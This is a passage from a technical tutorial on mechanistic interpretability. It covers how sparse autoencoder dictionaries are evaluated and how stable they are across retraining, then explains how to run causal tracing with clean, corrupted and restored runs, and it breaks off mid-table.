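Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept in labelled examples. To test for grammatical number, a researcher collects sentences with singular and plural subjects, finds the $k$ latents whose average values differ most between the two groups, and trains a simple classifier on those latents alone. High accuracy at $k = 1$ means that one latent is nearly enough to tell the groups apart, so the dictionary has not scattered the concept over hundreds of latents. The match may still be a coincidence, because with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept. Testing the classifier on new sentences excludes correlations that exist only in the original sample, but even an untrained direction can correlate with plurality in new sentences.

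A failed probe is also ambiguous, since a dictionary can contain a feature in a distorted form. Researchers have described three such distortions.

In **feature splitting**, one latent in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. A plural-subject latent might split into one for people and one for objects. If 60 of 100 plural subjects are people, the people latent detects 60% of plural subjects with no false positives. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is then 0.75, and adding the object latent raises it to 1. This jump from one latent ($k = 1$) to two ($k = 2$) is the sign of splitting. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reports it in Gemma Scope, an earlier suite of SAEs for Gemma 2. The probe for words that begin with "L" improved sharply with a second latent, while the probe for "N" hardly changed.

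**Feature absorption** makes a general latent fail to fire on some inputs where it should. For example, a plural-noun latent might fire on "dogs" and "cars" but not on "keys", because the decoder direction of a latent for the word "keys" already includes the plural direction. The SAE then needs one active latent for "keys" instead of two, which the sparsity objective favors. To detect absorption, a researcher looks for words that a probe on the full activation classifies correctly but on which the general latent doesn't fire. If a more specific latent fires on those words and its decoder direction points partly along the probe's direction, absorption is the likely cause. *A is for Absorption* found higher rates in wider and sparser SAEs. Between two checkpoints, absorption can look like forgetting, because the plural latent stops firing on "keys" although the model still represents the word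 as plural.

**Feature hedging** happens when an SAE mixes correlated features because its dictionary is too narrow to give each its own latent. Suppose "plural noun" ($f_1$) and "preceded by *the*" ($f_2$) are perpendicular features of length 1. Half of the plural nouns also have $f_2$, and $f_2$ never occurs without $f_1$. The SAE has a single latent, which equals 1 on every plural noun. If its decoder direction is $f_1$, the squared error is 0 when $f_2$ is absent and 1 when it is present, or 0.5 on average. If the direction is $f_1 + 0.5 f_2$, the error is always 0.25, so training favours the mixture. A latent shows signs of hedging if it contains part of a correlated feature and that part shrinks as the dictionary widens.

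In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) attribute hedging to the reconstruction loss and argue that SAEs on language models almost certainly meet both conditions for it. The usual remedy is a wider dictionary, which tends to make absorption worse. A researcher therefore can't avoid both problems by changing the width, and a latent that fires on most plural nouns may be the best available.

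### Editing one property and leaving the rest

Probing finds correlations, whereas RAVEL tests targeted edits by changing latents and checking the model's output on facts about named things. The researcher encodes the activation for "Paris", replaces some of its latent values with those for "Tokyo", and decodes the result back into the model. A training step selects which latents to swap. If the edit changes only the country, the model completes "Paris is in" with "Japan" but still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French". The final score averages cause (whether the target property changed) and isolation (whether the other properties stayed the same).

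The same design would also work for the running example. Copying the latents thought to encode number from "key" into "keys" should change the predicted verb from "are" to "is" without changing the model's predictions about locks and doors. If both change, the latents mix number with meaning.

RAVEL rules out latents that merely correlate with a property without affecting it. But because training selects which latents to swap, a good score may reflect that search more than the quality of the dictionary. Also, when the cause and isolation scores are averaged, an edit that changes nothing still gets about 0.5, because it scores about 1 for isolation and 0 for cause.

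### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested how much these scores depend on learned directions by training SAEs in which part of the network had to stay random. These baselines used the same data, settings and number of latents as the normal SAE.

The Frozen Decoder baseline fixes the decoder directions at random values and trains only the encoder and the biases. The Frozen Encoder baseline fixes the encoder matrix, which determines which inputs activate each latent, at random values and trains only the thresholds and the decoder. The Soft-Frozen Decoder baseline lets training change the decoder directions, but after each step it moves any direction whose cosine similarity with its random starting point has dropped below 0.8 back to that limit.

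The idea for the soft version came from observing ordinary training. After 5% of the steps, a JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds. Where the team tried two kinds of random starting directions, the table shows results for the kind they used in their main comparison.

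| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The team reports in its abstract that the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretability and editing scores come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder baseline and the probing score from the Frozen Decoder baseline, and neither does well on every measure. "Match" is also too strong, because across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and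 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used three seeds, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the baseline and the trained SAE perform equally well.

Still, the baselines score uncomfortably close to the trained SAE. The Frozen Decoder, whose directions are not learned, has a probing accuracy of 0.692. Guessing gives 0.5, so the Frozen Decoder's margin over chance is 87% of the trained SAE's. Even with a random encoder, about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

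The Soft-Frozen Decoder is harder to interpret because a latent held to a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting direction can still move substantially toward a feature. If $r$ is the starting direction and $f$ is a feature perpendicular to it, the direction $0.8r + 0.6f$ satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. The team correctly calculates that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with any given feature, but a latent at 0.6 could still be useful. However, their ablation is evidence against explaining the decoder's scores this way. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the largest possible cosine with such a feature to about 0.31, yet the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637.

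On Llama-3-8B, a JumpReLU baseline with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance, and its probing accuracy was exactly chance. This failed run still scored 0.485 on RAVEL, the editing test, which puts the test's floor near that value. The trained SAE scored 0.527, so the test has almost no room to show a difference at that layer. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the scores are well above the floor, so the near tie there is more meaningful.

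TopK's success on artificial data also did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where its frozen versions were as competitive as those of the other architectures.

Korznikov and colleagues present all this as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new SAE and comparing them with it on each metric separately. Doing so at every checkpoint would quadruple the compute needed to train the SAEs, and using only a few checkpoints would reduce that. An SAE trained on the step-0 model is a useful extra control because the text and architecture are the same but the model hasn't learned anything yet.

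### The SAEBench suite and its noise

*SAEBench* (2025), the standard software suite for comparing SAEs, includes most of these tests. Its metrics were meant to rank SAE designs, but researchers can also use them to check that the SAEs at different checkpoints are of similar quality. In either case, a difference between two scores is meaningful only if it exceeds the measurement noise.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured how much benchmark scores vary between runs by running each metric five times on one unchanged SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. If a metric's scores have a standard deviation $s$, the scores from two single runs must differ by about $3.93s$ for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

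| Metric | What it measures | Score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | Accuracy on 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| sae-probes, one latent | The same on 113 datasets, with a better-tuned classifier | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automatic interpretability | Accuracy of predictions from a latent's label | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | Cause and isolation of targeted edits | 0.706 | 0.004 |
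| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | Bias removed from a classifier | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | Damage to one classifier but not to related ones | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on skewed data, such as data in which every doctor is male. The researcher switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation uses one classifier per class, such as one per profession. The researcher switches off the latents that matter most to one classifier and checks whether the others still work.

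Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation both did badly in the audit. Chanin saved SAEs at many points during training and found that, with 500 latents switched off, both scores fell as training went on, which would mean that training made the SAEs worse. He also tested the metrics on artificial activations with 16,384 known features. At its standard setting of 10 latents, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. At the same setting, targeted probe perturbation scores did not correlate with how well the decoder directions matched the true features. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

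Sparse probing was more reliable. When the probe used one latent, its accuracy on single features had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the decoder directions matched the true features. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, even though the average cosine with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not check automatic interpretability or RAVEL this way because the artificial data involve no text or language model.

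Small differences between SAEs remain hard to detect. When Chanin compared four Matryoshka variants with three training seeds each, only 7 of 34 metrics separated the variants better than chance. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, and the other three were RAVEL and two versions of sae-probes.

The noise also affects the comparison with the frozen baselines. The trained SAE led the Frozen Decoder by 0.029 in one-latent probing, less than the 0.035 difference that can be reliably detected between two single runs on five datasets. Averaging over three seeds reduces the noise, but the two may still appear tied partly because the test is imprecise. The version with 113 datasets might separate trained from frozen dictionaries more clearly.

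### Whether SAEs are useful

If latents correspond to a model's features, they should help with practical tasks such as detecting a concept or steering the model's output. In 2025 several teams compared them with simpler methods on such tasks, and the results were discouraging. Chanin reports that Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built on SAE latents did worse than plain logistic regression on the activations. This held even with little data, wrong labels or a shift between training and test data, conditions in which a good dictionary might have helped. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar result on a safety-related detection task and announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority.

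Logistic regression has an advantage in detecting a known concept because it is trained on labels for that concept and can use every dimension of the activation, while the SAE learns its dictionary without those labels. An ordinary probe is therefore the better starting point for a researcher who already wants to track whether the subject is singular or plural through training. The results are less informative about the SAE's other use, finding properties that nobody thought to label.

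The evidence on steering is more disputed. To steer with an SAE, a researcher fixes one latent at a chosen strength $\alpha$ on every token and adds the reconstruction error back, which amounts to

$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_i)\,d_i$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the ablation used to test a latent's effect. *AxBench* (2025) compared steering methods by asking a language model to rate each steered answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: fluency, following the instruction and including the target concept. The overall rating is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. SAEs did worse than simple baselines, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best.

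In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the labels caused much of the problem. *AxBench* used labels that language models wrote for the latents, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen used the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users gave their questions on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each latent, they computed the share of tokens in a post on which the latent fires, and matched the latent with the tag that this share predicts best. They kept tags with at least 50 posts and latents whose measured effect on the output passed a threshold, then took the 50 best matches. They also tuned $\alpha$ for each latent, while *AxBench* used one value for all.

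On several forums, latents chosen this way steered the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model about as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small additions to the weights. A random sample of latents with their original labels performed about as poorly as *AxBench* had reported. With the alcohol latent switched on, for instance, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning about excessive drinking. Dropping the requirement that a latent affect the output made only a modest difference. Latents chosen for when they fire therefore mostly had the matching effect too, which is encouraging for the use of SAEs as measurements.

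Prompting still did better than the SAEs, so the claim in the paper's full title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" does not hold for prompting, the simplest baseline. Selecting the 50 best matches from a dictionary of 131,000 latents also makes the task easier. It shows that good latents exist, but the particular concept someone needs to steer towards may not have one. The method needs labelled data too, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of controlled damage to the model and consider it useful mainly in research, as a causal check on labels. When they repeated the procedure on Llama-3.1-8B with a public set of SAEs, they could not steer that model well.

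## Whether the same features return when the autoencoder is retrained

The tests so far evaluate a single trained SAE, so they do not show whether a second SAE, trained on the same activations with a different seed, would contain the same latents. The share of latents that recur across seeds is the natural baseline for a study of learning, because SAEs trained on two different checkpoints are unlikely to agree more than two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint.

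### Matching two dictionaries

The test starts with two SAEs that have the same settings and receive the same activations in the same order, but start from different random weights. Their latents have no common numbering, so the researcher first has to pair them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used this procedure:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every decoder direction in SAE A and every decoder direction in SAE B.
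2. Find the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the largest total similarity, using a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_i \cos\big(d_i^{A},\, d_{\pi(i)}^{B}\big)$$

3. Repeat both steps with the encoder rows.
4. Count a latent as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7.
5. Divide the number of shared latents by the size of the dictionary.

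A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance. Among 16,000 random directions in 512 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction typically has a cosine below 0.2. Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 still differ, since about half of each one's squared length is perpendicular to the other. The matched cosines fell into a high group and a low group, which makes a cutoff reasonable, but its exact value is a choice, and raising it lowers the fraction of features counted as shared.

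Many studies use a simpler rule that matches each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, so two latents can have the same partner. Suppose latent A1 has a cosine of 0.9 with B1 and 0.6 with B2, while A2 has a cosine of 0.8 with B1 and 0.3 with B2. Under the nearest-neighbour rule, both A latents match B1 and both count as shared. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because 0.6 + 0.8 is more than 0.9 + 0.3, and only A2 passes the threshold. Such conflicts are rare. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) applied both rules to decoder directions, and the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%.

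Requiring the encoder to match as well makes a much bigger difference. Jedryszek and Crook (2026, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*) and Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*) each scored a single set of SAEs under both a loose and a strict rule. The strict rule in the table is the one from step 4.

| SAEs compared | Loose rule | Loose result | Strict result |
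|---|---|---|---|
| Images of handwritten digits, L1 penalty | Nearest decoder cosine above 0.7 | 48.3% | 1.7% |
| Pythia-70M, TopK | Nearest decoder cosine above 0.7 | Under 10% | Under 2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK, 5 million against 500 million tokens | Encoder and decoder pairings agree, no threshold | 66.6% | 2.2% |

The strict rule may reject some latents that should count as matches, because the same decoder direction can need a different encoder row when the neighbouring latents differ.

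Cosines can also be too high for a reason unrelated to features. If the mean activation is large, directions close to it all point roughly the same way. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, grouped activations from Pythia-160M into clusters and compared the cluster centres. The centres' average cosine was 0.362, and subtracting the mean activation first reduced it to 0.002.

### How many latents return

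Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents on an MLP block of Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens, and found that 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Wider dictionaries and a larger $k$ reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

Training more SAEs recovers some of the missing latents, but slowly. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had good labels, so an accurate label doesn't guarantee that a latent will return. For example, one latent fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations and had a label score of 0.865, but the latent paired with it in another SAE fired on fragments inside words, and the cosine similarity between the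 two was only 0.10.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each latent returned across 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 small. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated the fraction of the other 95 that contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They called a latent stable if this fraction was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. The average fraction was about 0.75, with most latents near 0 or 1. The table shows how the type of SAE affected the result.

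| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

This agrees with Paulo and Belrose, who also found L1-trained ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs. But the L1 version needs 91 active latents to explain about as much variance as TopK does with 32.

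The ranking is not settled. In *Position* (2025), Song, Muhamed and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent across runs than standard SAEs in the settings they selected. Brzozowski and Chung report that different rates of dead latents may explain part of the disagreement.

### What the unstable latents contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether unstable latents matter by switching off random sets of them and comparing the damage with that from switching off stable latents. Unstable latents fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the team switched off four of them for every stable one. Switching off the unstable latents still barely changed explained variance or next-token loss, while switching off the stable ones did much more harm.

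Labels for unstable latents contained the word "substring" more often than labels for stable ones (39% versus 11%) and the word "phrase" less often (4% versus 32%). A latent for plural subjects in general would therefore be more likely to return than one for a particular word fragment.

The directions of unstable latents tend to lie in the same part of activation space in every run, so these latents are not simply noise. Two dictionaries can span the same space without sharing any latents. For example, take three features along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The directions (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) are also at right angles and span the same space, and the activation (1, 1, 1) is the sum of either set. No cosine between the two sets exceeds ⅔, so no latents match at a threshold of 0.7. An activation with only the first feature present would be evidence against the second set,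 which would need a negative latent value to rebuild it. The ambiguity is therefore worst for features that usually occur together.

In GPT-2, the unstable directions from one SAE accounted for those from another almost as well as for themselves. The effect also appeared in artificial data with 80 features in general position and 20 confined to a plane. Features in general position returned almost every time, while those in the plane returned about a quarter of the time.

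In the real model, though, the shared subspace is large. Its effective dimension is roughly 450 to 500, or 59–65% of GPT-2's 768, compared with about 80% for stable latents. Finding such a large subspace again after retraining is a much weaker result than finding a particular latent again. The team presents rotation within a shared subspace as one mechanism of instability but does not claim that it explains every unstable latent.

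When the team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply. Stability therefore passed a control that label scores failed, which makes it better evidence of learned structure than a readable label.

### One dominant direction

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a group of latents that are important but unstable. They trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models and ranked the latents by how much setting each one to zero raised the model's loss. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

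TopK SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features because of massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, often the first token of a text. These values can make a single direction account for most of the variance in the activations, 97% in GPT-2. A TopK SAE can reconstruct this direction in many ways. Suppose the direction is (1, 0) and an activation is (1000, 0). One latent along (1, 0) with a value of 1,000 reconstructs the activation, but so do two latents along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) with values of about 833 each, because their second components cancel. TopK favors neither solution as long as both stay within $k$ latents, so different seeds lead to different solutions.

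This also explains why such latents look important. Setting one of the pair to zero leaves about (500, −667), far from the original. In four models, the uncancelled part alone reproduced 88–100% of the damage. The high importance therefore comes mostly from disrupting the reconstruction, so it is poor evidence that the model uses that latent's direction.

An L1 penalty favours the single latent because its total is 1,000 instead of about 1,667. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised sharing among the top 50 from 6% to 95%. L0 and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction each changed by less than 1%.

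Another remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised top-50 sharing from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, it is enough to rank only the latents whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is below 0.01.

The team tested the corrected ranking on subject–verb agreement. They chose five latents from the top 50 and gave them the values from a sentence whose subject differed in number. A trial succeeded if the model's preference between "is" and "are" switched, but stayed the same when only another noun changed, as in "cabinets" for "cabinet". The original ranking, which used importance alone, had a success rate of 0% on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Leaving out the aligned latents raised the rates to 9%, 32% and 4% respectively, though these are still low.

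The same direction inflates explained variance. On Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The dominant direction's share of the variance has to be measured at each site because it varies within a model. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 93–94% at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the last layer.

These results can be reconciled with the finding that unstable latents matter little, because the latents that rebuild the dominant direction make up only about 1% of the dictionary. Across all latents, Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation between importance and stability, which fits the comparison of random groups by Gerasimov and colleagues. Removing the dominant direction left overall sharing at 44–68%, so most instability has some other cause.

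### Predicting stability from one run

Training many SAEs to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of stability in a single dictionary. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M and called a latent stable if it had a match in both of two other seeds. At $k = 64$, 64% of latents were stable after a billion tokens.

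The best single predictor of a latent's stability was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between the latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. It ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 82% of the time (chance is 50%), compared with 61% for firing frequency and 87% for six statistics combined.

The team had expected the opposite, because every seed would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room for rotation. A crowded latent could pass the threshold by matching some other direction nearby, so they compared when matched latents fire. The median correlation between matched latents was 0.90, while the second-best match had a median of at most 0.03, so the matches appear to be genuine.

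The predictor worked almost as well on Pythia-160M, but it worked on GPT-2 only after the team rescaled the statistics to that model. It also transferred poorly between stages of SAE training, scoring about 70% when fitted at 50 million tokens and applied at a billion, so researchers who use it should keep the training budget fixed.

The 64% is far higher than the under 2% that Jedryszek and Crook report for TopK SAEs on the same layer of the same model. Their strict matching rule explains only part of the gap, since matching on decoders alone still gave under 10%. Their dictionary was twice as wide, and differences in training probably account for much of the rest. A shared fraction is therefore hard to interpret without the full training setup.

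### How far more data helps

Longer training makes dictionaries agree more, up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable features fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion training tokens.

Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, the strictly shared fraction rose from 2% to 17% and then 29%, although reconstruction was close to the reference's much earlier. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28% to 47%. Because the amount of data differs between runs, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seed. The runs may also have started from the same weights, since in two of the three matched pairs that the paper prints, the latents have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely otherwise.

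The paper also proves that SAEs trained on more and more data converge to the same latents if, among other conditions, the best dictionary is unique. If several dictionaries are equally good, the proof does not show that more data will lead different seeds to the same latents.

### One useful description among several

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space rather than a complete list of the model's features. The well-labelled latents that appear in only one run support this view, since each run finds patterns the others miss. The plateau at 8% and the shared subspace, in which different sets of directions can serve equally well, also support it.

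Low agreement between dictionaries doesn't alone show that they are equally good. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, calls dictionaries with an average matched cosine of about 0.35 "different but equally valid decompositions". They could instead be equally poor, like most of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on artificial data.

### A defect that training can remove

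If features change between training runs because the loss function allows too many different solutions, a better loss function should make them more stable. The clearest evidence for this is that adding a small L1 penalty made GPT-2's top latents return after retraining, with almost no drawback. The evidence that any proposed remedy stabilizes the rest of the dictionary is weaker.

Aligned training, a constraint that Brzozowski and Chung also used to reduce dead latents, removes one way for two runs to differ. On Gemma-2-2B, nearest neighbours in two dictionaries were closer throughout training than with ordinary TopK. They report this as an average cosine similarity, so it is unknown how many more latents would pass a similarity threshold.

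Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. On Pythia-70M, this raised the strictly shared fraction of live latents from under 2% to about 35%. But at $k = 40$ it also cut the number of live latents from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared latents rose only from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect, but did not test, that an ordinary SAE with a smaller dictionary would learn similar latents.

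Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept those most likely to return, and briefly trained a new SAE from them. It reconstructed almost as well as a normal SAE and remained competitive on *SAEBench*, which is good evidence that a stable dictionary need not be a worse one. However, the method requires several full training runs, and the final training made some latents less stable.

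A remedy can also appear to work because the runs shared a starting point. Archetypal SAEs build every decoder direction as a weighted average of reference activations, and earlier work reported that they were very stable. Brzozowski and Chung point out that both runs in that comparison started from identical decoder directions. When they used random starts on Pythia-160M, the average distance to the nearest neighbour (1 minus the cosine) was about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK. Agreement between SAEs trained at different checkpoints from one seed may also partly reflect their common start.

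The evidence supports the defect interpretation for latents that reconstruct a dominant direction. The question remains open for the rest of the dictionary, and it would stay open even if every retraining produced the same latents. The sparsity penalty could make every training run learn the same wrong latents, as in the earlier example with two exact decompositions, so a latent that returns still has to pass a causal test.

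## How to run a causal trace

SAE latents still need a causal test, and causal tracing can provide one. It also works for attention heads, neurons and whole hidden states.

### Three runs and the effect of one state

For the running example, the clean prompt is "The keys to the cabinet" and the corrupted prompt is "The key to the cabinet". The trace needs three kinds of run:

1. **Clean run.** Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal states.
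2. **Corrupted run.** Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. **Restored run.** Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one state, such as the residual stream at position 1 after layer 5, with its saved clean value. The later layers compute as usual from this mixture.

The researcher repeats the third run for every state of interest. Testing all 80 residual-stream states of Pythia-1B on this prompt therefore takes 82 runs.

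Let $m$ be a score for the output, such as the probability of "are". The total effect (TE) of the corruption, the indirect effect (IE) of a state $s$ and its normalised recovery $R$ are

$$\text{TE} = m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corr}}, \qquad \text{IE}(s) = m_{\text{restored}}(s) - m_{\text{corr}}, \qquad R(s) = \frac{\text{IE}(s)}{\text{TE}}$$

Suppose "are" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.35 after restoring one clean state. The total effect is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, the indirect effect is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25, and the recovery is 0.25 / 0.50 = 50%. Recovery is negative if restoring the state lowers the probability of "are" below 0.10, and it exceeds 100% if restoring the state raises the probability above 0.60.

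Some values are known in advance, so they are good checks on the code. Position 0 comes before the changed word, so its states are the same in both runs and restoring them has no effect. Restoring the vector for "keys" before the first layer undoes the corruption, so it must recover 100%. Restoring the last state at position 4 must also recover 100%.

Indirect effects do not add up to the total effect. The states at position 1 after layers 3, 4 and 5 can all carry the subject's number, so each may recover most of the answer by itself. Recovery is also unstable when the total effect is small, because its denominator is close to zero. This is a particular problem at early checkpoints. Averaging IE and TE over many prompts and dividing the mean IE by the mean TE is safer than averaging the ratios.

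### The experiment that introduced causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the name "causal tracing" in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, retrieves facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They used 1,000 prompts that the model completed correctly, and corrupted the subject of each by adding Gaussian noise to its token vectors. The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, and they repeated each trace with ten noise samples.

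On average, the correct word had a probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. The reported average total effect is 18.6 percentage points. Two sites in the network had large indirect effects. The late site, in the last layers at the last token, was unsurprising because the model's prediction is computed from the output there. The early site, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, was a new finding. It lay several words before the prediction.

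The main text reports that the early site's strongest state, at layer 15, has an indirect effect of 8.7 points, nearly half of the total effect. The appendix reports that restoring a state there raised the probability to 15.0%, an increase of only about 6.5 points, or a third of the total. Either effect is large for one vector out of several hundred.

To find out which kind of block was responsible, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP or attention blocks alone. Restoring a single block had almost no effect, so they restored blocks in ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP blocks had an effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention blocks. At the last token of the prompt, restoring attention blocks had the larger effect, which peaked at about 8 points around layer 32. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs look up facts about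 the subject and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

They saw similar maps in four other models with 334 million to 20 billion parameters, but individual facts did not always fit the average. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not the last word of the name. They later edited facts in the MLP weights, but whether a trace predicts where such edits work is a separate question.

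### Noise or a swapped word

Gaussian noise is convenient because it needs no second prompt, but it gives the model an input unlike anything in its training data. The alternative is to replace the important word with a similar one that has the same number of tokens, such as "keys" with "key". This is now the usual textbook procedure. For example, *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, explains patching by swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum.

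Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two corruptions on GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. Restoring MLP outputs gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, as in the original experiment, but a hardly visible one with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, swapping gave the sharper peak.

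Their clearest evidence against using noise comes from indirect object identification, a task for which *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) had mapped a circuit in GPT-2 small. After "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". In this circuit, attention heads called name movers attend to a name and copy it to the output. Other heads, called S-inhibition heads, influence which name the name movers attend to.

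On clean prompts, the name movers attended to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.58. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" reversed the roles of the two names but left the mechanism intact. Adding noise to the second "John" split the attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. When Zhang and Nanda then restored the S-inhibition heads, the answer recovered fully after the swap (104%) but only by 49% after noise. The noise had therefore disturbed more than the information it was meant to remove, so a trace that uses noise can understate the importance of some heads.

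The noise level also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still find the correct answer. Like Zhang and Nanda, they recommend swapping words instead of adding noise. Noise remains an option when no matching word of the same length exists.

The choice of swap also determines which components the trace can find. A component that promotes verbs in general behaves the same after "keys" and after "key", so it will not appear in the map even if the model depends on it. In the name task, Zhang and Nanda found at most one of the three main name movers when they corrupted only the second "John". When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found all three with almost every method. Tracing several swaps is therefore worthwhile before concluding that a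 component plays no part.

### Probability, log-probability or logit difference

The same runs can give different results depending on the choice of score. In the worked example, suppose "are" and "is" share all the probability. The table shows the recovery of the same state under three scores.

| Score | Clean | Corrupted | Restored | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
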